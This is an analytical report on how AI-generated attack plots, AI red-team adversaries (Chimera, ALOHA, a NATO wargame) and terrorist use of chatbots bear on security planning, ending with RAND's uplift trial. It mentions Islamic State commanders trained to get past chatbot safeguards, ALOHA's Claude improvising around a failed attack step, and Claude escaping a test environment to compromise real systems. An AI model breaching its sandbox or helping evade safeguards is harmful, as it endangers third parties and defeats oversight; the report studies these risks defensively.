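A longer list of plots may not help an analyst who can't tell which ones matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has time to investigate 20 plots. Her colleagues have thought of 20, two of which justify a new defence. An AI system adds 200 more, four of which justify one. The list now has six worthwhile plots, but if she picks 20 of the 220 at random, she will find about 0.5 of them on average, compared with two if she had investigated only her colleagues' plots.

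The analyst needs a way to screen the list quickly. If her screen keeps 80% of the worthwhile plots and 10% of the others, about 26 remain, and she can expect to find 3.7 worthwhile ones by investigating 20 of them. If it keeps 20% of the others, she can expect to find about two, which is no better than before the AI system added anything. So in this example the AI system helps only if she can quickly discard more than four-fifths of the poor plots while keeping most of the good ones.

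Jackson and Frelinger propose two questions that could be used to screen threats. Planners should first ask whether existing security work can deal with the threat, perhaps with small changes. If it cannot, they should ask how likely attackers are to carry it out successfully, and give most attention to the threats that are easiest to execute.

Asking whether existing security is enough can also reduce leakage. For example, fifty plots against a building may all rely on the same unguarded door. The team can record that the door needs a guard and delete the plots, keeping no more detail than a security game contains. Ranking plots by ease of execution is riskier because the ranking is itself an attention hazard.

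In *Putting the Lid on the Devil's Toy Box*, Andrew Fox (2018), an analyst at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, sets out a fuller procedure for threats from technologies five to ten years from the market. He recommends a team that includes science fiction writers. The team brainstorms scenarios, tests the rough versions by playing the attacker, ranks them, works up the top dozen in detail and ranks those again. Fox orders the final list by destructiveness, so a devastating attack that is very hard to carry out could rank high on his list but low on one based on Jackson and Frelinger's second question. A chatbot that produces hundreds of plots speeds up the brainstorm but gives the team far more to do in the later phases, which are four of the seven.

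Vivid plots can also distort priorities. On 1 September 2026, at an event hosted by the House Homeland Security Committee, NCITE researchers let members of Congress and their staff try AI models without safeguards, to show lawmakers a threat that many of them had not seen. Pedro Allende, the DHS under secretary for science and technology, said that typing in a request yourself has an effect that a written briefing cannot match (NCITE, 2026). He is probably right, but the demonstration would have been just as striking if the plots had been unworkable or available through a search engine. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, it was evidence of plausibility. Lawmakers deciding how much to spend also need evidence of performance and observed use.

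NCITE's published experiments have measured the originality, quality and harmfulness of people's ideas, their trust in AI and their wish to carry the ideas out, but not whether analysts who read AI-generated plots make better defensive decisions. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same site and budget, and supplying only some of them with AI-generated plots. An independent red team would then test each team's defences using attacks that were not on any team's list, while the researchers recorded how much time each team spent on threats that did not materialise. The tabletop exercises that NCITE plans with DHS would be a convenient place to start, provided that someone scores the teams' performance. A harder test would use an AI adversary that acts over many steps and adapts when the defenders respond.

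## AI systems that play the attacker in exercises

Three recent projects had AI act as the attacker over many steps, instead of answering a single request for a plot. Chimera simulates a company in which some employees are malicious. ALOHA replays cyberattacks against copies of computer systems. In a wargame at George Mason University, a chatbot played Russia in an Arctic crisis. Only ALOHA produces a working attack for the defender, and it is the easiest of the three to check.

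### Malicious employees in a simulated company

To find malicious insiders, companies use programs that search activity logs for suspicious behaviour. Training these programs takes many labelled examples, but companies rarely release their logs. *Chimera* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a simulator that generates ordinary office activity along with the attacks hidden in it.

The simulated organisations were a technology company making a video game, a financial firm designing a fund and a medical institution analysing seasonal flu. Each had 20 employees and ran for a simulated month. Each employee is a small group of AI agents, in which one plans the work and another carries it out with a browser, files and a command line. Employees have job titles, access rights and personalities based on the Myers-Briggs types. They meet to agree a monthly plan, break it down into weekly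 and daily plans, email each other, and change their schedules after conversations. Every employee writes a daily report, which feeds into the next day's planning and keeps its behaviour consistent.

Some employees also have a malicious objective. Yu and colleagues drew 15 attack scenarios from public records of real cases. The attackers include traitors, outsiders using a stolen account, and careless staff who do damage unintentionally. The researchers chose and outlined each attack in advance, so the agent decides only how to carry it out. The software picks a time that suits the employee's schedule, and the agent adapts the steps to its surroundings while doing its normal job.

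The defender receives about 25 billion log entries, covering logins, emails, web browsing, file operations, network traffic and low-level system activity. Because the simulator schedules the attacks, it can label the malicious entries automatically. The logs are training data for detectors, and they record what a defender can observe of an attack, not a plan for carrying one out.

Yu and colleagues tested four existing detectors on the logs. They scored them with F1, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are real attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that the detector catches):

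F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The detectors' F1 scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 on the three simulated organisations, compared with 0.91 to 0.96 on CERT, an older synthetic dataset. At the technology company, for example, one detector caught 95% of the attacks, but 27% of its alerts were false, which gives an F1 of 0.82. Yu and colleagues interpret the lower scores as evidence that their data are both harder and more realistic. The scores do show that the data are harder, but they don't establish realism, because random noise would also have lowered them.

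When Yu and colleagues trained detectors on CERT and tested them on Chimera's logs, three of the four flagged everything as an attack. They report that detectors trained on Chimera's logs generalize better to other data. That is clearly true of only one detector, which scored between 0.74 and 0.80 on every dataset it had not trained on. The others' scores varied widely, and two fell as low as 0.25.

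A company also can't use the scores to estimate how many false alarms to expect. In the tests of the CERT-trained detectors, about three cases in ten were attacks, far more than any normal office would see. In a hypothetical example, suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of innocent cases. About 80% of its alerts are correct if 30% of cases are attacks, but fewer than 1% are correct if one case in a thousand is an attack.

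To check realism, five security experts rated 100 entries from each dataset on a scale of 1 to 5. Chimera's logs averaged 4.20 and CERT's 1.78, but CERT is a weak comparison, since one of its sample emails describes the ballet *Sylvia*. TWOS, a more interesting comparison because it was recorded from real people, averaged 4.25. However, those people were students in a five-day competition. In an earlier version of *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) noted that there were only six teams and that they were active around the clock, unlike most offices. The experts also read short samples of logs, so they could judge whether an email looked like an office email, but not whether a disgruntled employee would behave that way for a month.

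Some of the simulated employees' behaviour reflected the language model running them rather than real office life. With identical instructions, the average working day ended at 19:48 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and at 22:47 with DeepSeek's model, apparently because the DeepSeek agents got stuck polishing documents over and over. The GPT-4o employees communicated about eight times as much as those run by Google's Gemini. A detector trained on such logs may partly learn patterns specific to one model.

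Yu and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with imitation websites, and reviewed every attack profile beforehand. Anyone can download the code and the attack definitions from the project's repository, fish98's *Chimera*, under an open licence. The definitions are fairly abstract and based on public cases, so they probably give little help to someone planning an insider attack. A company's own version could be much more sensitive. The simulator accepts a real organisation's roles and systems as input, which should make the logs more faithful. A company that entered its own roles and systems and then tested its detectors would have a record of the attacks they miss.

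### Replaying an attack on a water plant

ALOHA, a tool from the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), automates adversary emulation, in which defenders rebuild a known attack and run it against their own systems. Defenders usually learn about an attack from a written description, according to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). Reconstructing the attack can then take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. ALOHA does most of this work using Anthropic's language model Claude and the open-source emulation tool Caldera.

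A user describes the attack in plain English. ALOHA turns the description into a series of actions and runs them against a copy of the target in an isolated, offline environment. The defenders strengthen the defences that failed, and ALOHA attacks again to test the changes. They can repeat this as often as they like. The defenders end up with a working attack and evidence about whether their defences stop it.

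The main test, in summer 2025, targeted a simulated water treatment plant that PNNL operates for CISA. The attack had more than 100 steps and took three hours instead of weeks. PNNL's announcement presents the three hours as the time needed to defend the plant, but Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes them as PNNL's estimate of the time needed to reconstruct the attack. The narrower claim is easier to believe, because repairing a weakness can take far longer than demonstrating it.

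Neither account mentions a human team rebuilding the same attack for comparison, so the saving is an expert estimate, not the kind of measurement Vaccaro and colleagues ask for. In another example, Kristopher Willis, one of ALOHA's developers, says in SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* that rebuilding the attacks in a leaked criminal manual once took 20 to 30 days and now takes ALOHA about an hour. Even if these estimates overstate the saving several times over, it would still be large.

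Anthropic gave PNNL access to Claude, and PNNL provided expertise and a more realistic test environment than an AI company would have. Anthropic learns how someone might misuse its model and uses the results in its safety work. PNNL, however, depends on Anthropic for access. Loc Truong, who leads the project, told IT Brew that language models may one day refuse to emulate attacks even for approved users, and that researchers would then have to reach an agreement with the companies (IT Brew's *ALOHA tool uses GenAI to emulate adversaries*). One possible solution is to give vetted users access to cyber-capable models.

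It is easy to check whether an attack replayed by ALOHA reached its objective, but a replay can succeed without following the original attack. In one run, a prepared step failed and Claude found another way to reach the same goal. Truong told SIGNAL Media that the system had gone outside the original plan, which he saw as a strength. This is useful to a defender who wants to know whether any way in remains open, but it is a problem for one testing whether a repair stops the original attack, because she may now be watching a different attack. ALOHA lists the tools and commands it uses, so she can compare them with the written description, but she has to remember to do so.

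It is harder to establish whether the system behaves like the people behind the attack. Most automated emulation tools do not let users match the adversary's behaviour to a particular group's, according to *Bounty Hunter* (2025). In *From Promise to Peril*, Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues (2025) argued that language models adapted poorly as a scenario changed, and that tests in controlled environments miss the complexity of live networks. Later developments have weakened the first criticism. Within months of the paper's publication, ALOHA recovered from a failed step, and by July 2026 AI could power every stage of a cyberattack (DiMolfetta, 2026). The second criticism still applies, since a copy of a water plant may lack some of the oddities of a real one.

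ALOHA's output is the most dangerous of the three if it leaks, because it is tested operational knowledge. A tool like this also makes written accounts of attacks more hazardous. Such an account used to be of limited use to anyone without a skilled team to reconstruct the attack, but with ALOHA it may be nearly all they need.

Truong would like to release ALOHA as open-source software. Willis is more cautious, and any release would first have to pass a review. IT Brew reports that the team still has to work out how to prevent misuse. The developers particularly want to help small IT teams that cannot afford expensive security tests, but there are so many of these teams that it would be hard to vet them all. Releasing ALOHA's code would not release Claude, so Anthropic could still refuse requests or suspend accounts. However, someone might connect the code to an open-weight model.

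Keeping ALOHA private would not keep the underlying ability from attackers. An unknown group used Claude to try to take over a Mexican water utility in a campaign from December 2025 to February 2026 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Attackers who can already use AI this way would gain less from ALOHA, though a ready-made tool would still save them work.

An exercise can also do damage if its isolation fails. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of Claude in July 2026 and found three incidents in which the model had reached the open internet from a partner's test environment and compromised real systems.

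### A chatbot as Russia

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a wargame to test whether an AI system could play a convincing adversary. Human experts usually play that part, but they are expensive and hard to find in large numbers, and they have their own biases, as Wolfe (2026) explains in *Playing the Adversary*, the institute's report on the game.

Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played the alliance. An off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT, which was not OpenAI's newest model at the time, played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, with a naval escort, anchored near Svalbard in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights. In each of five turns, the AI had to produce a single national decision, which could combine military, diplomatic and economic moves. The NATO players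 had 30 minutes to reach a majority view, and if they failed, the alliance took no collective action that turn. A gamemaster checked the AI's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

In its instructions to the AI, the institute gave each Russian institution a numerical weight, with the largest going to Putin's regime. It also included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Events could shift the weights slightly. For instance, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force.

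The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia then judged how plausible the AI's behaviour had been. They found its moves coherent from turn to turn, and its use of ambiguity and deniable pressure reminded them of real Russian conduct. The AI also invented a legal justification for Russia's presence, and the allies had to debate how to challenge a claim that was baseless but sounded plausible. Another of its moves divided them over whether to keep pressing or show restraint.

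The AI was calmer than the Russia the specialists knew. It made no nuclear threats and showed none of Putin's style of provocation. It raised the pressure in small, regular steps, sometimes seemingly regardless of what NATO did. The specialists expected swings between restraint and sharp overreaction. Its plans ran smoothly, without the corruption, shortages and garbled communications that hamper real Russian operations. It also made factual mistakes. The Latvian attaché pointed out that a treaty the AI had cited did not provide for the zone it had declared, and the AI offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. Its proposal for a UN-hosted environmental conference seemed to serve no particular aim.

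Wolfe traces several of these failures to the instructions, which penalised escalation, described institutions but not Putin's temperament, and left out Russia's military intelligence service. They also did not ask the AI why it preferred one action to another, so its explanations mostly described what a move achieved. The instructions can be fixed, but they also make the good results less convincing. If the designers tell an AI to avoid escalation and it stays below the threshold of open war, its restraint is poor evidence that it understands Russia. The payoffs that experts supply for a security game have a similar weakness.

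The game also had no human team playing Russia for comparison. The institute had compared people with a language model in a US–China game in December 2023. People and the model made materially different choices, which led to widely varying outcomes, according to the National Security Institute's press release *GMU Scalia Law School's NSI Cyber and Tech Center* (2023). Without a human team playing Russia in 2025, nobody can tell whether experts would have divided the allies more effectively, or whether almost any competent opponent would have divided them.

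A game against an AI attacker gives defenders a rehearsal and a record of how their own side reacted. That record may be more sensitive than anything the AI wrote. Wolfe suggests using AI adversaries to find where allies' interests diverge under pressure, and a real adversary would value the same findings. The published report describes the disagreements in general terms and, apart from small details such as the Latvian correction, does not attribute positions to countries.

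### From a state to a terrorist group

The wargame's results may not apply even to other crises between states. Small Wars Journal (2026), describing two other Arctic wargames, notes that escalation in the Arctic hardly resembles the patterns NATO has studied elsewhere. Replacing a state with a terrorist group is a much bigger change than moving to a different region.

Russia has institutions that a designer can assign weights to, decades of recorded behaviour, and specialists who can say when a move looks wrong. A small group may have none of these, and a lone attacker has no institutions at all. The personality of one or two people therefore matters more than it does for Russia, and the AI was worst at representing personality. A single set of weights also could not represent every group, because some want territory, others want publicity, and a group may change its mind or split.

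Sparse records are a problem in cyber work too. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) cites research in which language models attributed attacks to groups inconsistently and overconfidently, especially with few labelled examples. Chimera is not much help with violent groups either. Yu and colleagues write that it does not model politically motivated scenarios, although their table lists politics as a possible motive for two of the 15 attacks. An employee who steals designs for money may behave quite differently from one who wants to help a violent movement.

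If an AI playing a disorganised group leaves out the group's quarrels, shortages and mistakes, the defender's planner prepares for a more capable enemy than she faces. The same omissions could make a leak more harmful, because the group could get a better plan than it would have made itself.

### What a defender can check

ALOHA can run an attack to help show whether it would work. A planner worried about a physical attack can use a mock adversary force, as the NRC does at nuclear plants, although this is slower and more expensive. Neither method shows whether a particular attacker would choose that attack. Expert opinion, which the wargame relied on, can show only that an adversary's behaviour looks plausible. Wolfe acknowledges that the accuracy of an AI adversary is inherently difficult to validate.

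One partial check is to give the model the information available before a past decision and ask it to predict what the attacker did. Suppose it has to choose among four options for each of ten decisions. Random guessing would get six or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score of six would be reasonable evidence that the model had learned something about the group. With only three decisions, guessing would get at least two right about 16% of the time, and only a perfect score would be as convincing as six out of ten. The check also works only if the model did not read about the outcomes during training, which rules out most famous attacks and may leave no usable decisions for a new group.

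Researchers could also have a human team and an AI system play the same adversary, then ask specialists to judge the moves without knowing which player made them. Repeating the game would show whether the AI behaves consistently. These tests would still measure how well the AI imitates experts' idea of the attacker, which may be wrong.

Successful checks also make leaks more serious, because someone who steals the results no longer has to work out which plots are feasible. A log from ALOHA would show which attacks work against the system it copied, at least until the defenders made their repairs.

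## What violent groups and lone attackers have used AI for

A leaked attack plan does harm only if an attacker can use it. Cases in which attackers have already asked AI for help provide some evidence on whether they can. Tech Against Terrorism, which also tests how AI models answer terrorists' requests, tracks these cases. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30, involving at least 11 AI tools, and had linked them to more than 70 deaths.

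### What the tracker counts

The tracker counts an act of violence or a plot only if the case is publicly known and the attacker used AI as an "operational assistant", according to a summary by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. This seems to leave out groups that use AI only for propaganda. The total includes killers with no political cause, so it is not a count of terrorist attacks.

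The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, counts more narrowly. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, and analyses twelve plots in which attackers had used chatbots. It opens with a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that he used AI in the potential planning, but most details remain confidential, so researchers can learn that a suspect used AI long before they learn what answers he got.

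AI has helped attackers in very different ways in the known cases. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2025) lists a foiled plot in Singapore, an attempted attack on Israeli police officers, the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, a school stabbing in Finland and an explosion in Las Vegas. The 16-year-old responsible for the stabbing in Finland used AI both to prepare and to draft his manifesto. Small Wars Journal, which has its own database of 2025 plots, found that attackers used AI to learn, to visualise what they planned and to refine their tactics in conversation. A picture of a planned attack may strengthen someone's resolve, but it teaches him much less than a conversation about why his plan might fail, and a simple count of cases doesn't show that difference.

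The death toll is even harder to interpret. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism found an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT for research before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. This links the deaths to AI, but it does not show that the cell would have failed without it. In Las Vegas, the person who died was the man responsible, who took his own life. Counting his death in the total would not help show whether AI makes attacks deadlier.

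The ratio U, which compares performance with and without AI, shows how much the total leaves open. Suppose that U measures the attackers' chance of success, and that a successful attack kills as many people as it would have without AI. Then

share of deaths due to AI = (U − 1) ÷ U

AI accounts for about 12 of the 70 deaths if U is 1.2, about 47 if U is 3, and none if U is 1, even though every attacker used AI. U could be below 1 if attackers failed because they trusted bad advice. The tracker has no comparison group from which to estimate U.

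The number of cases would also rise as chatbots became more common, even if chatbots helped no attackers. Most attackers now presumably own a phone, but few people would call their attacks "phone-enabled". GNET similarly notes that it is difficult to isolate what AI contributed to the cases in Las Vegas, Finland and New York, where a man arrested in June 2025 said he had used AI.

*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 reports from security services in 23 EU countries and found that the terrorist threat was persistent but not fundamentally transformed. This is some evidence that AI has not had a very large effect so far, but most of the reports came out in 2025, too early to cover many of the cases in the tracker.

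### Boko Haram's AI units

Until recently, most of what outsiders knew about organised groups' use of AI came from traces in forums and messaging channels. Experts concluded that the groups mainly used it for propaganda, disinformation and recruitment, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). That evidence was bound to overrepresent propaganda, since groups publish it but hide their planning.

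Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, asked former fighters instead. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade, but she told France 24 that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust-building.

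Her study, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, came out on 10 July 2026. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, it describes fighters using AI to solve problems at every stage of an operation, from preparation to the review afterwards. The fighters asked for help with weapons, tactics, logistics and avoiding detection. Both factions had set up dedicated AI units and trained members to use chatbots. Juelich said in an interview for eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* that terrorist groups had adopted AI faster and more systematically than researchers had thought.

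The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the group used at least six well-known chatbots and that the Islamic State had trained some of its commanders to get past the chatbots' safeguards. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as writing that users had got past "some safeguards", which doesn't mean the safeguards were useless.

These interviews are much better evidence of adoption than online posts, because the interviewees had been inside the group and Juelich spoke to many of them more than once, so she could check their accounts. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover.

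Juelich's interviews are weaker evidence of uplift because they rely on memory, and former fighters may exaggerate their old group's sophistication or play down their own part in its violence. The study also had no comparable unit working without AI. Small Wars Journal reports that Juelich acknowledges the study's limitations, and that the uplift today may be confined to planning attacks and troubleshooting. The interviewees had already left the group when they spoke to Juelich, so they were describing older models. A group using today's models might gain more.

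One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). If he is right, AI saved the group some dangerous experiments, but his statement does not show how often the advice was correct or how many experiments the fighters still had to run.

### The case for scepticism

In May 2026, two months before the Boko Haram study appeared, sceptics argued that generative AI makes terrorists' existing work more efficient without giving them new abilities. They accept that terrorists use it and will use it more. A chatbot can speed up an attacker's research on a target, but he could already do that research from his laptop with search engines, maps and public images. A chatbot can also mislead him with invented facts, and his questions may leave evidence for the police.

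The sceptics judge a technology by what it can do, how easily attackers can get it and what it achieves in practice. Generative AI is easy to get, at least where people have reliable internet access, but it does less well on the other two criteria. For example, producing propaganda faster does not mean more people will believe it, especially when everyone else is producing more material too. Radicalisation usually depends on personal relationships and circumstances, and nobody has shown how a chatbot could automate it at scale.

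Much of the sceptics' evidence is historical. Terrorists have been quick to adopt new means of communication, from newspapers to social media, because they want an audience. For attacks, they tend to prefer methods that are cheap, reliable and readily available, and they innovate mostly by finding harmful uses for ordinary objects. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in unconventional weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious ability to use them. Political leaders later warned of terrorist cyberattacks, but investigators have yet to confidently attribute a destructive one to a terrorist organisation.

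False alarms about AI-enabled terrorism also divert money from other security work, and frightening claims can gain credibility simply through repetition. The sceptics point out that fear of terrorists obtaining weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. They still want analysts to imagine new threats, but to check them against evidence.

The Boko Haram study contradicts part of this argument. A group in a poor region with patchy internet had created specialist AI units, so adoption was neither slow nor confined to propaganda. But the main claim still holds, because the group mostly used AI to improve things it was already doing. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes a middle position. It predicts that extremists will rely on widely available tools, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

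If terrorists prefer simple and available tools, as sceptics argue, they have good reason to choose an open-weight AI model without refusals. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* summarises the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's view that violent extremists are attracted to technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to obtain, portable and easy to hide. An open-weight model without refusals, running on a private computer, has most of these features. Its user needs no account, and no company can read the user's questions or cut off access.

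This is a strong reply to the idea that AI is too exotic for terrorists, but it does not show that a privately run model would be much use to them. The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people have at home. Someone can rent access to one, but the company running it may be able to see what he does. A smaller model can run at home, which is more private, but it gives weaker answers.

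The known cases mostly involve ordinary commercial services. DW reported in July 2026 that researchers had seen extremists splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, which suggests they weren't satisfied with the free models they could run at home. But commercial services may appear more common only because their use is easier to detect. A model run on someone's own computer leaves no records with a company, so investigators are less likely to learn of it unless they seize the computer.

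### Is knowledge the bottleneck?

The two sides disagree most about why plots fail. A chatbot could make a large difference if would-be attackers fail mainly because they don't know what to do, but better information will help much less if they fail because they lack practical skill, materials, nerve or the ability to keep a secret.

A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. Let each term be the chance that an attacker gets past that obstacle, given that he has got past the ones before it:

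chance of success = knowledge × skill × materials × nerve × secrecy

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the knowledge term from 0.5 to 0.9 and changes nothing else. Everyone's chance of success rises by a factor of 1.8. A novice who scores 0.5 on each of the other four terms goes from about 3% to 6%, while an experienced group that scores 0.9 on each goes from about 33% to 59%. So AI can matter even when knowledge is not the main obstacle, and it may matter most to people who have already overcome the other obstacles.

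But experienced groups usually know more already. If the knowledge term starts at 0.95, even perfect information can raise the chance of success by only about 5%. Sceptics make the same point when they argue that a chatbot has little to add to the simplest attacks, which require almost no special knowledge.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) supports the sceptics on catastrophic weapons. Knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle to building them, since there are also material and organisational barriers. Some groups may not want such a weapon, because they depend on local people for recruits and resources and would lose their support by killing indiscriminately. But the paper accepts recent research suggesting that AI is lowering the knowledge barrier, and leaves open how strong the other barriers are.

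Broekaert and Clarke explain why skill is a separate obstacle, drawing on research that distinguishes explicit knowledge, which someone can write down, from tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. By the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, the Islamic State's weapons had deteriorated, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had been killed. If written instructions could easily have replaced those engineers, their deaths should have mattered less.

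A chatbot is more useful than written instructions in one respect, because it can respond to a user's particular problem. An experienced colleague can often tell someone which step he got wrong, and Boko Haram's use of AI for troubleshooting suggests that chatbots can take over part of that role, though they cannot supply manual skill or experience.

Chatbots could also affect an attacker's resolve and his ability to keep his plans secret. Over a long conversation, a chatbot might reassure a hesitant attacker or treat his project as worthwhile. It might also talk him out of it, but that case would probably never appear in a tracker. An attacker who can ask a chatbot for advice has less need to approach other people, any of whom might inform on him. But if he uses a commercial service, the company may keep his messages and report him.

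In September 2026, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that AI companies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction although terrorists already kill thousands of people a year by conventional means. He thinks the most likely danger is that AI will help terrorists plan those attacks better. Technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks, and easier access to information can reduce both. He wants companies to hire experts on conventional threats, work with law enforcement to find suspicious accounts, and strengthen safeguards around conventional weapons.

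Brobst is persuasive about where the danger lies, and the Boko Haram study supports him. His historical comparisons are less convincing evidence of how large the danger is. He attributes most of the difference between the 2015 San Bernardino attack, which killed 14 people, and the Paris attacks of the same year, which killed 130, to knowledge, planning and logistics. But a married couple carried out the San Bernardino attack, while the Paris attackers worked in several coordinated teams, and some had fought in Syria. A chatbot could have given the couple a better plan, but not more people or combat experience.

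If a chatbot makes a complicated attack look manageable, an amateur who would have succeeded with a simple one may try the complicated one and fail. He may also spend longer preparing, which gives the police more time to find him. Capable groups, however, could do more harm with better planning.

On present evidence, AI seems more likely to make existing groups somewhat better at what they do than to turn large numbers of incompetent people into effective attackers. That could still be serious. Broekaert and Clarke expect only a moderate increase in the severity of the more likely scenarios, but warn that small gains in efficiency can add up over time. A group that carries out hundreds of operations has many more chances to benefit from such gains than a lone attacker who makes one attempt.

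### What court records could and could not show

Court records could provide some evidence that a tracker cannot. Time-stamped messages can show whether a defendant had already decided to attack before he consulted a chatbot, and whether the model refused. His browsing history may show that he found the same information elsewhere. Investigators can compare his plans before and after an answer, and forensic experts can sometimes say whether following the advice would have worked. Together, this evidence could distinguish a plot that AI changed from one in which the attacker ignored the chatbot's reply.

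Prosecutors have little reason to establish uplift, though. They usually need to prove what a defendant intended and did, and a message asking for help can be strong evidence of intent even if the answer was useless. A guilty plea may end the case before anyone examines the advice in detail. If the attacker dies, as in Las Vegas, there is normally no criminal trial. Defendants also have reasons to exaggerate or minimise the part AI played, so a statement like the New York suspect's needs checking against his messages.

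Even a complete record of one case cannot show what would have happened without AI. Researchers could compare many plots that used AI with many that didn't, but the two groups of attackers might differ in other ways. If 30% of plots succeeded in both groups, AI might have made no difference, or it might have helped weaker planners catch up with stronger ones. Court records also become available months or years after the events, when attackers may be using much better models. These records omit people who gave up after a refusal, along with many of those who used a private model and were never caught.

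Publishing the messages in full would create an information hazard, since a successful attacker's chat history could show others which questions are worth asking. Courts could instead let a small group of vetted researchers read the messages and publish only a coded summary of each case. The summary could leave out the model's advice and record only the kind of help the attacker sought, whether the model refused, whether he had found the information elsewhere and whether his plan changed afterwards.

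## RAND's randomised trial of attack planning with and without AI

Researchers can estimate how much an AI model helps with attack planning by running a randomised trial, in which they decide by lot who gets the model and then compare how well the two groups do. Court records don't allow this comparison, because they cannot show how a plot would have gone if the attacker had never used a chatbot. In January 2024, RAND published the first well-known trial of this kind on attack planning. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether the language models of summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack better than they could with the internet alone.

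### Fifteen teams and eight judges

Forty-five researchers took part, 27 from RAND and 18 from the firm Gryphon Scientific. They worked in teams of three, each playing a malign non-state group. The four scenarios featured a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction with political allies, and a private military company.

The main comparison involved 12 teams, three for each scenario. One of the three had only the internet, while the other two also had a language model, either "LLM A" or "LLM B". Each team had seven weeks to write an operation plan, with a limit of 80 hours per member. Most teams included someone with experience of biology and someone who knew language models, but not all members were bioterrorism specialists.

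Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans separately, then met for two days to discuss their disagreements and scored them again. Mouton and colleagues combined the two fields' scores into one:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 5 in one field and 1 in the other gets about 2.2, while a plan that scores 3 in both gets 3. The formula penalises lopsided plans because an attack fails if either half fails.

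Without the internet-only teams, the results would have looked more alarming. The models produced some troubling text, and one team said LLM B had given it the information it needed. That team's plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the 12. The US audit office's covert test of four chatbots had no control group like the internet-only teams.

### The scores

| Teams | Number | Average viability |
|---|---|---|
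| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 |
| All teams with a model | 8 | 3.30 |

The teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than the teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64), and researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%. Neither model made a significant difference on its own, and the judges rated none of the plans satisfactory.

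LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the internet. LLM B answered more freely, but checking its answers took time. Mouton and colleagues tested both models only with their safeguards in place.

RAND also gave one of the scenarios to three extra teams, each with a model. Two of these teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. Their plans came last and third from last of all 15. The third team was highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. RAND added it after the regular teams had struggled to get useful help. It scored 5.24, the highest of all.

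The chat logs and interviews indicated that the team owed that score to careful reading of published research, not to the model, so it may not show that a skilled user can get much more out of a model. The score may also be too high. Only four experts judged this plan, and they skipped the discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the plan behind that of the best regular team, which scored 5.11.

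None of the three extra teams was matched with a team that had only the internet, so nobody can say whether the models helped or hindered them. It is a pity that the two inexperienced teams had no such comparison, because much of the worry about AI concerns people like them.

### How much the result can rule out

A trial this small can easily miss a real effect. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.25 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better, so the models could have raised the average score from 3.5 to 4.3 without the trial detecting it.

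Mouton and colleagues wrote that they could have detected a change of about one point, but given how much the teams' scores varied, a true improvement of that size would have produced a significant result only about half the time. They estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large, though the published scores suggest closer to 17 times. The 15 teams had already put in up to 3,600 hours of work between them.

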